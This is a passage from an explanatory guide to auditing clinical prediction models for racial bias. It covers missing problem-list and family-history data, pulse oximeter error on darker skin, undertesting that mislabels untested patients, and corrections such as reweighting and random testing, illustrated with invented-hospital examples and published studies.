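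*Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) tested several of these treatments on a model that repeatedly predicts bloodstream infections caused by central lines (tubes in a large vein). The flag generally gave better ranking and calibration than filling in values, and took the least time. According to the article, a flag relies on the reasons for the blanks staying the same. If a computer fault at the invented hospital erased the vital signs of 100 low-risk patients, a model that had learned to give blanks a 30% risk would send 100 alerts for 5 infections. An auditor should therefore recheck flags after any change in forms, staffing or software.

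### An experiment with fuller records

In *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance* (2023), Teeple, Smith and colleagues altered real records to test how missing entries affect predictions. They used TriageGO, a program that recommends how urgently emergency patients need care. Its inputs are age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, means of arrival and the problem list, where clinicians record a patient's medical conditions. Race is not an input. A condition not on the list counts as zero, whether the patient lacks it or nobody entered it.

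The data covered 61,782 visits by 37,196 Black and non-Hispanic White patients to the emergency department of Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. The researchers trained the model on patients' problem lists on arrival. They then scored the test patients twice, changing only the problem list. The first score used the list on arrival, and the second used the list at the end of the visit, which included conditions staff had added since arrival. The table shows the results for predicting hospital admission. The false-positive rate is the share of patients who were not admitted but whom the model flagged.

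| Predicting admission | Black patients, list on arrival | Black patients, list at end | White patients, list on arrival | White patients, list at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| False-negative rate | 41.7% | 27.3% | 38.5% | 22.6% |
| False-positive rate | 19.9% | 22.6% | 26.4% | 31.6% |

Fuller problem lists cut missed admissions by about 14 points for Black patients and 16 for White patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. The racial gap in missed admissions widened from about 3 points to 5, while false alarms rose more for White patients. Results were similar for critical outcomes (death in hospital or direct admission to intensive care), where the false-negative rate fell from 67% to 58% for Black patients and from 70% to 58% for White patients. Teeple and colleagues conclude that gaps in the problem list are unlikely to cause large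 racial disparities in this model.

The experiment may have missed part of the problem because the lists at the end of the visit were less complete for Black patients. On arrival, the list was empty in about 36% of visits in both groups. By the end, it was still empty in 24.1% of Black patients' visits and 20.4% of White patients' visits. Black patients more often left without being seen (15.1% against 12.6%) or went home from the emergency department (61.9% against 51.6%), so staff had less chance to update these patients' lists.

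The gain in accuracy is probably overstated as well. Admitted patients collect more diagnoses than patients who go home, so a long list partly reflects the admission that the model is supposed to predict. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the analysis without updating sepsis and acute kidney injury, two conditions that can start during a stay. But this does not address older conditions that staff recorded only because the patient was admitted. Two of the researchers also stood to receive royalties from TriageGO.

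An auditor can use the same design with better data. Staff would take a full history from a random sample of patients of each race on arrival, and the auditor would score each patient with and without that history. This includes patients who go home early and uses no information from after arrival.

### Oxygen readings and skin colour

An input can be present for every patient and still be wrong. A pulse oximeter, for example, is a clip that shines two wavelengths of light through a fingertip. Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs them differently with and without oxygen, so the device can estimate how much of the haemoglobin is carrying it. Skin pigment probably changes how much light gets through, which could make the estimate wrong. The accurate method is to analyse blood drawn from an artery.

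In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in 903 patients at 24 intensive care units in England. They tested five oximeters that the National Health Service had lent to Covid-19 patients at home, and collected 11,018 pairs of readings. They measured each patient's skin tone with an instrument, because recorded race is a poor guide to it. Oximeter readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin, depending on the device.

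This had a large effect on who would have got help. The home scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower. When true oxygen was 92% or lower, oximeters showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of readings for people with lighter skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for people with darker skin. Depending on the device, these falsely high readings were 2.3 to 7.1 times as common for people with darker skin.

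Small errors matter because many patients are close to the cutoff. If a patient's true oxygen saturation is 92% and readings vary around that value with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 16% of readings will be above a 94% cutoff. If the device also reads one point too high on average, about 31% will be.

American studies have found a similar pattern. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites a *New England Journal of Medicine* study of patients whose oximeters showed 92% to 96%. Their true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients. These are percentages of patients who looked fine on the oximeter, while the English figures are percentages of patients who really had low oxygen, so the two are not comparable. Among 1,061 children in hospital, *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found that oximeters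 missed low oxygen in 9.6% of readings for Black children and 5.8% for White children.

There is less evidence about the harm this does. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that patients with hidden low oxygen fared worse than other patients, but that the studies were too few and differed too much to show whether the condition harms Black patients more.

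A model that uses oximeter readings inherits their error. If it learned that a reading of 94% means low risk, it will rate a dark-skinned patient as low risk when the oximeter reads 94% but their true oxygen level is 91%. Counting missing values will not reveal this. The error also carries information about race. In *Bias in vital signs?*, a model predicted patients' ethnicity with an AUC of 0.72 from heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings, but only 0.60 when arterial oxygen measurements replaced the oximeter readings.

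An auditor can check the error at a particular hospital by comparing oximeter readings with arterial results taken a few minutes apart, separately for each group. This is useful because Martin and colleagues did not assess hospitals' bedside monitors. But staff mostly take arterial blood from very ill patients, so the comparison may not hold for other patients. The auditor can also lower the readings of Black patients by one point, rerun the model and count how many patients cross the cutoff. If hardly any do, the model does not depend much on this input.

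### What the US regulator requires of oximeters

The FDA has not yet finished its new guidance on the problem. Its 2013 guidance recommends but does not require that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review, a trade magazine, reports on an analysis of the summaries the FDA publishes when it clears a device for sale. Only 25% of summaries since 2016 contained any term for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the guidance. Using such a term does not prove that the manufacturer tested the device properly.

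The FDA warned patients and doctors about the limits of oximeters in 2021 and held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024. In January 2025 it issued new draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), marked "Not for implementation". The draft asks manufacturers to test devices across the range of skin pigmentation and to put a prominent statement on the label of those that perform comparably for everyone, as Healthcare Dive reports. It leaves out general wellness devices, including many sold in pharmacies or online. Manufacturers of oximeters already on the market could submit their data for review, which the FDA intends to complete within 30 days, and the agency proposed to publish a list of the devices that pass, according to Undark (2025).

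The 2013 guidance remains in effect until the draft is final (FDA, *Pulse Oximeters*). On October 1, 2026, the agency published its priorities for the fiscal year ending September 2027. It put the oximeter guidance in the second tier, so it will publish the final version that year only if resources permit (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version will only be a recommendation. An auditor should therefore not assume that an FDA-cleared oximeter works equally well on dark skin, and should ask the hospital which oximeters it uses and the manufacturers for their test data.

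### Family history and bowel cancer

People whose parents or siblings have had bowel cancer are more likely to get it, so doctors may screen them earlier or more often. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, examined whether family history works equally well as an input for Black and White people.

The data came from the Southern Community Cohort Study, which enrolled people from 2002 to 2009, mainly through community health centres in 12 southeastern states. The sample had 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 who had never had bowel cancer, 69.1% Black and 30.9% White. At the start, participants answered "yes", "no" or "don't know" to whether each parent, full brother and full sister had had cancer, and named the type. Follow-up surveys, cancer registries and death records showed who developed bowel cancer in the next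 ten years.

Only 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history of bowel cancer, compared with 8.4% of White participants, and 7.2% of Black participants answered "don't know", compared with 4.4% of White participants. Yet Black participants got bowel cancer slightly more often, at 1.5% against 1.3%. Zink and colleagues took this as a sign that family history was less reliable for Black participants. Their main analysis grouped "don't know" with "no".

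An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, and for a rare disease it is almost the same as the ratio of the risks. After adjusting for age, White participants who reported a family history of bowel cancer had 1.74 times the odds of the disease compared with those who did not (95% interval 1.25 to 2.38). Among Black participants, the odds ratio was 0.98 (0.72 to 1.29), so a reported family history showed no clear association with the disease.

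The researchers then built two models from the same inputs, including age, sex, weight, smoking, family history and past screening. The race-blind model used a single weight for family history, with an odds ratio of 1.26, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. The race-adjusted model also included race, which allowed a different weight for each group. Its odds ratios for family history were 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. Among people who reported no family history, its estimated odds were 1.38 times as high for Black participants as for White participants.

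The race-blind model predicted too little cancer for Black participants and too much for White participants. The race-adjusted model was better calibrated for both. Ranking accuracy, measured by AUC on the half of the data held out for testing, barely changed. It rose from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants, from 0.612 to 0.613 for White participants and from 0.606 to 0.613 overall. Small changes are expected when the scores of a whole group rise by a similar amount.

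The change had more effect on who would count as high-risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the people in the top half of predicted risk under the race-blind model, less than their share of the sample, and 74.4% under the race-adjusted model. In a test set of about 39,000 people, the race-adjusted model therefore puts roughly 1,600 more Black people in the top half, and roughly 1,600 fewer White people. It also raised the Black share of the top 25%, 10% and 1%. If a clinic offered screening based on predicted risk, removing race from this model would mean that fewer Black people were offered screening.

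### Can missing answers explain the result?

Zink and colleagues argue that Black participants' family histories were more often missing from the data, so a "no" was less reassuring. An example with invented numbers can show how large this effect could be. Suppose that among 10,000 people, 1,000 have a family history and a 4% risk of cancer, and the other 9,000 have a 2% risk. The table shows what an analyst would see under different recording errors.

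| What is on record | Cancers among people with a recorded "yes" | Cancers among everyone else | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of family histories | 36 of 900 (4.0%) | 184 of 9,100 (2.0%) | 1.98 |
| 50% of family histories | 20 of 500 (4.0%) | 200 of 9,500 (2.1%) | 1.90 |
| 50% of family histories, and a wrong "yes" for 5% of people without one | 29 of 950 (3.1%) | 191 of 9,050 (2.1%) | 1.45 |

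When some "yes" answers are missing, everyone with a recorded "yes" still has a family history, so that group's risk stays at 4%. The people whose answers are missing are counted in the much larger group with no recorded family history, and they hardly change its risk. Even if only one family history in ten were recorded, the ratio would be 1.83, so missing "yes" answers alone cannot produce an odds ratio of 0.98.

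Wrong "yes" answers lower the ratio more, because they put people with ordinary risk into the small high-risk group. A participant might say that a parent had bowel cancer when it was stomach cancer. But with the risks in the example and 5.9% of people answering "yes", about 60% of those answers would have to be wrong to bring the ratio down to 1.29, the top of the interval for Black participants.

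Chance may have made the difference between the two groups look larger than it is. About 3,200 Black participants reported a family history, and at a rate of 1.5%, only about 48 of them would have developed cancer. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01), so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

Screening is another possible explanation. People who know their family history may have more colonoscopies, in which doctors can remove growths before they turn into cancer. Suppose half of family histories are on record, and screening halves the risk for those 500 people. They would have 10 cancers (2.0%) against 200 among the other 9,500 (2.1%), a ratio of 0.95. The models adjusted for screening before the study began but not during the ten years after. But screening could explain the racial difference only if a known family history led to more effective screening for Black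 participants than for White participants, which seems unlikely given Black participants' poorer access to care.

Zink and colleagues added education, income and health insurance to their analysis, in case these explained the link between race and risk. They treated "don't know" as a separate answer, and then grouped it with "yes". They also defined the cancer outcome in other ways, in case some cancers had gone unreported. Their results held each time. None of these checks can detect a wrong "yes" or "no". That would require comparing the answers with the relatives' own medical records.

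Missing family histories also explain little of the higher risk that the model gave to Black participants without a reported family history. In the example, even if no family histories were recorded, the risk among people without a "yes" would rise only from 2.0% to 2.2%, a 10% increase. The difference in odds in the model was 38%. Zink and colleagues say this difference probably has several causes, including screening, access to care and environment. Most of the rise from 66.1% to 74.4% therefore probably comes from the higher cancer rate among Black participants, and only a little from the quality of the family-history input. The finding that the race-blind model underestimated their risk holds either way.

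### Better data, a flag or separate weights

Better data is the only remedy that gives the model new information about each patient. In the race-adjusted model, a Black participant's "yes" to a family history of bowel cancer adds almost nothing to the score. That is right on average, but it means the score barely rises for a Black woman whose mother really did have the disease. If staff asked about each relative and checked the answers where they could, her "yes" might count for as much as a White woman's. Forms should at least have separate entries for "no", "doesn't know" and "nobody asked".

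This takes staff time, and it cannot correct existing records or help patients who do not know their family's history. Better devices also take time to reach hospitals. The pilot study *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* found almost no difference in a laser prototype's readings between people with light and dark skin, but the FDA has not approved the device for clinical use.

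A flag for missing values is easy to add and does not require knowing a patient's race. It works if missing values are recorded as blanks and a blank means the same thing for everyone. It cannot correct an oximeter reading that is one point too high, or separate "no" from "never asked" in a problem list that stores both as zero.

Separate weights for each group use data a hospital already has and can help when an input predicts less well for one group, as in the family-history study. But they require enough cases in each group, and 48 cancers are not many. They also require recorded race, which is often missing or wrong and is a crude stand-in for skin tone. Zink and colleagues warn that adding race may not help if the model fits chance patterns in the data or learns from a biased label. There is also a wider dispute about whether medical formulas should include race at all.

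If staff can ask the question again or repeat the measurement, the hospital should prioritize collecting better data. Separate weights can serve as a stopgap if the auditor finds that they reduce errors at the hospital's own cutoff, but they need an expiry date. If staff start taking full family histories from Black patients, a model that gives those patients' answers no weight will keep doing so until someone retrains it.

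## Find the patients whose outcome was never tested

A model with complete and accurate inputs can still go wrong if it learned from incorrect labels. For many conditions, the label depends on a test that a doctor may or may not order. The auditor should read the definition of the label and note every step that needs a clinician's decision, such as ordering a blood culture or scan, or entering a diagnosis code. The auditor should then make a table showing, for each recorded race, how many patients had the test, how many of them tested positive, and what label the developer gave to untested patients.

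### Why developers label untested patients as healthy

Developers usually label untested patients as not having the condition. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) gives models for sepsis and for infections caught in hospital as examples.

Developers have practical reasons to assume that untested patients don't have the disease. Paying clinicians to search thousands of charts for missed cases would cost too much. A model trained only on tested patients might work only for the small share of patients who get the test, while a hospital wants a score for everyone. Sometimes the definition itself counts untested patients as negative, as with the sepsis label that requires a culture. The assumption is often right, but it is wrong for patients who are ill and never got the test, and it distorts comparisons when one racial group has more of them.

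Undertesting can also start a loop. When doctors order fewer tests for a group, the records contain fewer cases, and a model trained on those records gives the group lower scores. If doctors then use the scores to decide whom to test, they order even fewer tests, and the next version of the model is trained on those records. Chang and colleagues describe the loop as a risk and did not observe it in a hospital. But *Predicting Laboratory Test Ordering in Emergency Departments* proposes a model that could start one. The model predicts which patients will get laboratory tests, and the paper suggests using it to make doctors reconsider tests for patients who are unlikely to get them. The same study found differences in testing by race and insurance. If doctors have been ordering too few tests for Black patients, the prompt would appear more often for those patients and discourage the tests they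 have been missing.

### Do Black and White patients get the same tests?

The same research group later measured the difference in emergency departments, using records of Black and White adults at two teaching hospitals, one in Boston and one in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues reported the results in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (2024). In the raw Boston data, 69.6% of White patients' visits included a complete blood count, compared with 60.5% of Black patients' visits. But the White patients' median age was nine years higher, and nurses had rated their cases as more urgent on average. The researchers therefore matched each Black patient's visit to a White patient's visit with the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score (the urgency rating from arrival), and dropped visits without a match. This left 94,320 visits in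 Boston and 141,510 in Ann Arbor.

Matching cut the Boston gap in blood counts from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. The table shows the remaining gaps in four tests, all statistically significant. A plus sign means White patients got more tests.

| Test | Boston | Ann Arbor |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | +1.7 points | +2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel (salts, sugar, kidney function) | +1.5 points | +1.9 points |
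| Blood culture | +0.9 points | +0.7 points |
| Troponin (a sign of heart damage) | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

In Boston, 10.3% of White patients' visits and 9.5% of Black patients' visits included a blood culture. Cultures are rare, so this gap of 0.8 percentage points means Black patients' visits were about 8% less likely to include one. The relative gap is the one that matters for a sepsis label that requires a culture, because patients who weren't cultured can't receive the label.

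Matching shows that age, sex, complaint and triage score do not explain the remaining gaps, but not what does. The researchers did not match on medical history, and doctors may have known about other illnesses or noticed something that nobody wrote down. Matching also cannot show which group got the right number of tests, since White patients may have had unnecessary blood counts or Black patients may have gone without necessary ones. The results cover only matched visits, which were 51% of Black patients' visits in Boston and 69% in Ann Arbor.

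The triage score could itself be biased. If nurses rate Black patients as less urgent than equally ill White patients, matching on the score pairs Black patients with healthier White patients and makes the testing gap look too small. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the analysis without the triage score, so any such bias probably had little effect.

Which racial group is tested less depends on both the setting and the test. *Does the Use of Diagnostic Testing Vary by Race and Social Vulnerability* (Mupanomunda, Cosimi and colleagues, 2025) counted tests at 85 hospitals of one US health system in 2023. In 2.4 million emergency visits, White patients had more of every test except a combined one for Covid, flu and RSV. In about 750,000 hospital stays, they had fewer of most tests, including blood cultures. These figures are not adjusted for age or diagnosis. *Potential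 source of bias in AI models* found that Black patients with sepsis in intensive care were slightly more likely than White patients to have their lactate measured on the first day (odds ratio 1.19). But the study included only patients who met the definition of sepsis, so it could not include those whose sepsis doctors had missed. *Images in Black and White* found significantly less use of CT and ultrasound among older Black patients who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain. An auditor therefore has to measure the gap at the hospital in question, for the test the label depends on.

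### Missed infections at the invented hospital

Suppose doctors at the invented hospital find 80 of the 100 infections in White patients and 60 of the 100 in Black patients, and that these shares are the same for high-risk and low-risk patients. This gap is much wider than the matched study's, which makes its effects easier to see.

| | True rate | Recorded rate, White patients | Recorded rate, Black patients | Recorded rate, both groups together |
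|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 30% | 24% (48 of 200) | 18% (36 of 200) | 21% (84 of 400) |
| Low-risk | 5% | 4% (32 of 800) | 3% (24 of 800) | 3.5% (56 of 1,600) |

The model's scores are too low whether or not its inputs include race or a race proxy. If they do, it learns separate scores of 24% and 4% for White patients and 18% and 3% for Black patients. Otherwise, it learns 21% and 3.5% for everyone.

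The usual calibration check, which compares scores with recorded labels, gives the wrong answer here. The model that can tell the groups apart passes because it gives high-risk Black patients a score of 18%, and exactly 18% of them have a recorded infection, although their true risk is 30%. The model that cannot tell the groups apart fails because it scores both groups at 21%, while the recorded rate is 18% for Black patients and 24% for White patients. It therefore seems to overestimate Black patients' risk, but lowering their scores would move them further from the true risk. The model that fails the check is the better one for Black patients, and the difference affects decisions when the cutoff lies between 18% and 21%.

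AUC within each group does not reveal the problem either, because it stays at 0.72 when measured against true infections. The error shows only when patients of different races are ranked together. Cross-group AUC is the chance that a random infected patient from one group scores higher than a random uninfected patient from the other. For the model that can tell the groups apart, it is 0.94 for infected White patients against uninfected Black patients, but only 0.51 for infected Black patients against uninfected White patients. With correct labels, both would be 0.72.

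Real auditors do not know which patients were truly infected, but the recorded labels give almost the same two numbers (0.93 and 0.50), so this check is worth running. It is not conclusive on its own, because a similar gap would appear if Black patients really had fewer infections.

### When unequal testing leads to unequal accuracy

Unequal testing does not always make a model rank one group's patients less accurately than another's. The 2022 paper by Chang and colleagues works out when it does. It distinguishes unequal testing, where different shares of two groups get a test, from undertesting, where patients with the same risk are less likely to get the test if they belong to one of the groups. Formally, group 1 is undertested relative to group 0 if

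∫ max(0, P₀(test | r) − P₁(test | r)) dr > 0,

where r is the patient's risk. The integral adds up only the risk levels at which group 1 gets fewer tests, so extra tests for its low-risk members cannot make up for missing tests among its high-risk members. A healthier group may get fewer tests without any undertesting. If one group is sicker and both get tests equally often, there may be undertesting even though the overall rates match.

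The paper then considers three ways groups can differ and gives conditions under which neither the ordinary AUC nor the cross-group AUC shows a gap.

| How the groups differ | Example | Condition for no gap |
|---|---|---|
| They have the same inputs, and the same inputs mean the same risk | An idealized case | None, even with undertesting |
| Their inputs differ, but the same inputs mean the same risk | High blood pressure is more common in one group | Doctors undertest only the lower-risk group, or miss no cases |
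| They have the same inputs, but the same inputs mean different risks | Heart attacks cause different symptoms in women and men | The group is an input, and within each group doctors test patients in order of their true risk |

If the groups do not differ at all, a model cannot tell them apart, so missed cases lower everyone's scores equally. If doctors undertest a lower-risk group, they miss relatively few cases because that group has few cases. If doctors test strictly in order of risk, they miss the least obvious cases first, and the remaining labels still rank patients correctly.

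These proofs make the strong assumptions that the inputs perfectly determine who is ill, that tests are always right, and that doctors test everyone above a fixed risk level and a random few below it. In real data, and at the invented hospital, patients with identical inputs can have different outcomes, which is how the hospital's model can have such unequal cross-group AUCs although both groups are equally ill. The results also cover only the order of the scores, so a model can meet every condition in the table and still give scores that are far too low.

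Chang and colleagues tested the theory on simulated patients with ten inputs. The gaps in AUC and cross-group AUC grew each time doctors raised the risk threshold for testing the higher-risk group. When doctors instead raised the threshold for the lower-risk group until they missed nearly all its cases, the AUC gap never exceeded 0.01 and the cross-group gap stayed between 0.04 and 0.06, close to the results of a model trained on true outcomes. In simulations where the same inputs meant different risks for the two groups, the gaps widened as the groups' risk patterns diverged and as one group got fewer tests.

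An auditor can decide where to look hardest by comparing the distribution of each input across groups, which is easy with standard statistical tests. If the inputs differ, it matters most whether doctors undertest the higher-risk group, and finding out requires some knowledge of how ill the untested patients are.

### Train on tested patients only, or give them extra weight

One remedy is to drop the untested patients from the training data. This works if tested and untested patients with the same inputs have the same risk, that is, if P(ill | inputs, tested) = P(ill | inputs). The table shows two ways doctors at the invented hospital could have found the 48 and 36 infections among high-risk patients.

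| How doctors choose among high-risk patients | Tests, White patients | Positive | Tests, Black patients | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 160 | 48 (30%) | 120 | 36 (30%) |
| The ones who look sickest | 100 | 48 (48%) | 60 | 36 (60%) |

If doctors choose whom to test at random, the tested patients give the true risk of 30% for both groups, even though Black patients got fewer tests. If doctors test the patients who look sickest, and the record doesn't show how sick they look, a model trained on the tested patients will greatly overestimate the risk for untested patients. The higher share of positive tests among Black patients is also a warning sign that doctors may have waited for clearer symptoms before testing them, though it could also mean that Black patients were more often ill.

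Dropping untested patients costs data as well. At the Boston hospital, only about a tenth of the matched visits included a blood culture.

Reweighting uses the same tested patients but counts some of them more than once. If doctors tested 120 of 200 high-risk Black patients, each tested patient counts as 1.67 patients, and the 36 infections become 60, the true number. This keeps the kinds of patients doctors test most often from dominating the model, but it needs the same assumption, that tested and untested patients in a group have similar infection rates. If doctors tested only the 60 who looked sickest, each counts as 3.33 patients, and the 36 infections become 120, twice the true number.

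Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, note that reweighting also fails when doctors follow strict rules. If doctors order cultures only for patients with a fever, no tested patient can represent those without one. If they test only one in 100 patients of a certain kind, that patient's result counts 100 times, so a single unusual case can distort the model.

*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) describes a way to calculate an upper limit on a model's average error in the whole population. The method reweights patients by the known causes of selection, such as age and income, and assumes the worst case for the other causes. Liu, Wang and Altman designed it for people who never enter a dataset, but the reasoning could extend to untested patients. The other causes must appear somewhere in the hospital's data,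 so the method cannot account for what a doctor saw and did not record.

Relying on tested patients can distort an audit as well as a model. Suppose another model at the invented hospital flags 50 of the 60 Black patients whose infections doctors found, but 10 of the 40 whose infections they missed. Its false-negative rate is 17% on the recorded infections and 40% on all of them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same point about decisions generally, and proposes using a second model to predict the unseen outcomes before comparing groups, so the comparison depends on how accurate those predictions are.

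### Estimate the missing outcomes

Chang and Wiens developed a method that estimates the outcomes of untested patients while it trains the model:

1. Train a risk model on the tested patients.
2. Train a second model to estimate each patient's chance of getting the test, using the inputs and race.
3. Give each untested patient the estimated risk as a provisional label, and let tested patients keep their real results.
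4. Retrain the risk model on everyone, with a penalty that lowers the estimates of untested patients who were likely to get the test.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates stop changing.

The penalty offsets the higher scores that well-tested groups would otherwise get from their more complete labels. It hardly affects patients whom doctors almost never test. The method assumes that, among patients with the same inputs, race affects who gets tested but not who is ill. That assumption would fail in the bowel cancer study by Zink and colleagues, where Black participants had a higher risk than White participants with similar inputs.

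The researchers used simulated data, so they knew who was really ill. In the main example, a quarter of the people got the test, and one group had half the other's illness rate but was tested twice as often. A model that treated untested people as healthy had a median AUC of 0.657, compared with 0.787 for the new method and 0.815 for a model trained only on tested people. But the new method was more dependable across different simulated illness patterns. Its worst AUC was 0.768, compared with 0.623 for training only on tested people. Every method left large gaps between groups when doctors tested very few people, and training only on tested people was enough when doctors tested most people.

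The researchers also took records of 5,301 Black and White hospital patients, about 90% of whom had received a blood culture, and hid some sepsis labels according to invented testing rules. The method reached an AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the labels. A model trained on the uncorrected labels did worse than chance, according to the university's announcement, *Accounting for bias in medical data* (Smith, 2024). However, three of the eight alternative methods left a smaller gap between Black and White patients. An AUC of 0.633 is also low, so the experiment shows that the method can nearly match a weak model. Real doctors may not follow the invented rules when deciding whom to test.

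Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, account for things a doctor sees but does not record. In their model, a person's risk depends on the inputs plus an unrecorded part, and the chance of a test depends on that risk plus other factors, such as access to care. The data alone are consistent with many answers, because the untested patients could all be ill or all be healthy, so the researchers add outside knowledge. This is either the share of the population that has the disease or a factor, such as height, that should affect testing only through risk. On 200 simulated datasets, each kind of knowledge generally made the estimates more precise and accurate. They also applied the model to 54,746 British women aged 45 or younger, who seldom have mammograms, and its estimated risks predicted breast cancer diagnoses.

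At the invented hospital, an auditor who knew that 10% of all patients had infections would expect 200 cases, see 140 on record and conclude that 60 were missing. To find out that 40 of the missing cases were Black patients, the auditor would need a separate infection rate for each group. Published rates based on diagnosis records would not help, because they would contain the same error.

When a disease worsens slowly, people in groups that doctors rarely test tend to be diagnosed late, once symptoms make a test unavoidable. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to estimate how many people have undetected early disease, and what their labels would have been if doctors had tested them as often as the best-monitored group. The method assumes that the disease progresses at the same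 pace in everyone, that tests are always right, and that doctors test all groups equally often once the disease is advanced.

In simulations, the undertested group had 1.34 times as many cases as an ordinary model predicted. The correction brought this ratio to 1.01 when all its assumptions held and to 1.20 when tests missed some cases. When the disease progressed faster in the undertested group, the ratio was 0.90, so the corrected model predicted too many cases.

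The researchers then predicted kidney disease in 123,460 UK Biobank participants. Among people without diabetes, the correction changed the ratio from 1.55 to 1.01. Leaving ethnicity, sex and deprivation out of the inputs kept it at 1.55. They calculated these ratios with labels that their own method had filled in, so the 1.01 is weak evidence of how many people really had kidney disease. Race also had a minor influence on testing compared with diabetes. People with diabetes had about ten times the odds of being tested, while non-White participants had 1.5 times the odds of White participants, again the opposite of the gap many auditors would expect.

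### Test a random sample, or measure everyone

All these corrections rest on assumptions that the records cannot confirm but tests that do not depend on a doctor's judgement can. UK Biobank tested participants' blood when they joined, whether or not they seemed ill. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. It found no diagnosis or treatment on record for 19% of those with blood values in the range for diabetes, 32% of those in the range for poor kidney function and 62% of those in the range for anaemia.

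The researchers trained one set of models on recorded diagnoses and another on blood results, using the same inputs for both. Each model then picked the 10% of people without a diagnosis who seemed most in need of a test. The models trained on recorded diagnoses found 26% fewer people with blood results in the diabetic range, 23% fewer with poor kidney function and 29% fewer with anaemia.

For diabetes, the model trained on recorded diagnoses found 32% of the undiagnosed non-White participants with diabetes values, while the model trained on blood results found 89%. Both found the same share of White participants. Finding more cases required many more tests, because the model trained on blood results picked 74% of all undiagnosed non-White participants instead of 26%, and only about 3% of those it picked had diabetes values. Some participants with diabetes values may not have been ill, since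 the blood marker can be higher in South Asian and Black people than in White people with the same blood sugar. The records showed the reverse pattern for anaemia. Among participants with anaemia values, 57% of non-White and 36% of White participants already had it on record.

A hospital that cannot test everyone can test a random sample of the patients whom doctors did not test. Suppose the invented hospital had 200 high-risk Black patients, and doctors tested the 60 who looked sickest and found 36 infections. If the hospital tests a random 70 of the other 140 and finds 12 infections, it can estimate that all 140 had 24. Adding the 36 already on record gives 60 infections in 200 patients, or 30%. With so few tests, the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 37%, but even 25% is well above the recorded 18%.

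The sample also shows whether training on tested patients is safe. It is not safe here, because 17% of the sampled patients had an infection, compared with 60% of the patients doctors chose to test. Low-risk patients need a much larger sample, because if doctors again tested the sickest-looking ones, fewer than 3% of the untested ones are infected. Patients must agree to the extra test, and those who refuse may differ from those who accept. Blood cultures also sometimes pick up bacteria from the skin, which could lead to needless antibiotics.

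A random sample can also be used to train a model. Jeong and colleagues trained a model directly on blood results from a random 10% of the training participants. For diabetes and kidney function, it did as well as a statistical correction of the recorded diagnoses, and for anaemia it did better. But 10% was roughly 15,000 people, which is more than most hospitals could test, though a smaller sample is enough to check a model.

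Waiting for later diagnoses is cheaper, but it can favour the wrong model. Among the anaemia models that Jeong and colleagues compared, the one that best predicted diagnoses over the next five years was the worst at identifying people whose blood values indicated anaemia at the start. For diabetes, which doctors usually recorded within a few years, later diagnoses were a reasonable substitute. A single blood result is also an imperfect standard. Of 23 participants whose blood values indicated diabetes and who still had no diagnosis at a second examination a few years later, only 43% still had such values.

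Deaths are recorded whether or not a doctor ordered a test, and the records are nearly complete. An auditor of a sepsis model can therefore check whether Black and White patients with the same score die at the same rate within 30 days. But most infected patients survive, and some patients die of other causes, so death may be a poor measure of sepsis.

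## Check what the model was trained to predict

A label can be a poor measure of illness even when it is recorded accurately for every patient. Insurers' records show accurately what they paid for each patient's treatment, but a model trained to predict those costs will give a low score to a seriously ill woman who rarely gets treatment. Extra tests would not correct her label, because the recorded cost is already right.

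### Write down the goal and the label

For each model, the auditor writes down both what staff need to know to make the decision and the exact label the model was trained to predict. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) calls these the "ideal target" and the "actual target".

The label can be hard to find. In the playbook's example, an auditor asks the head of a care team what its "risk engine" predicts and is told "risk". The auditor finds only in the developer's promotional material that the score forecasts each patient's health care costs over the next year. The auditor then asks how the team uses the score, and learns that they use it to find patients whose health is likely to get worse and offer them extra help. The table shows what an auditor might write for this model and three others.

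| Decision | Goal | Label | Why they may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets a place in a care programme | Health needs that extra help could reduce | Next year's medical costs | Some ill patients get little care |
| Whom to test for diabetes | Having diabetes | A doctor's diagnosis of diabetes | Some people rarely see a doctor |
| Who should get a knee replacement | Knee damage that causes pain | A radiologist's grade for the X-ray | The grading scale may leave out some painful damage |
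| Who gets a free ride to an appointment | Would come if offered a ride | A missed appointment | Some patients miss appointments for other reasons |

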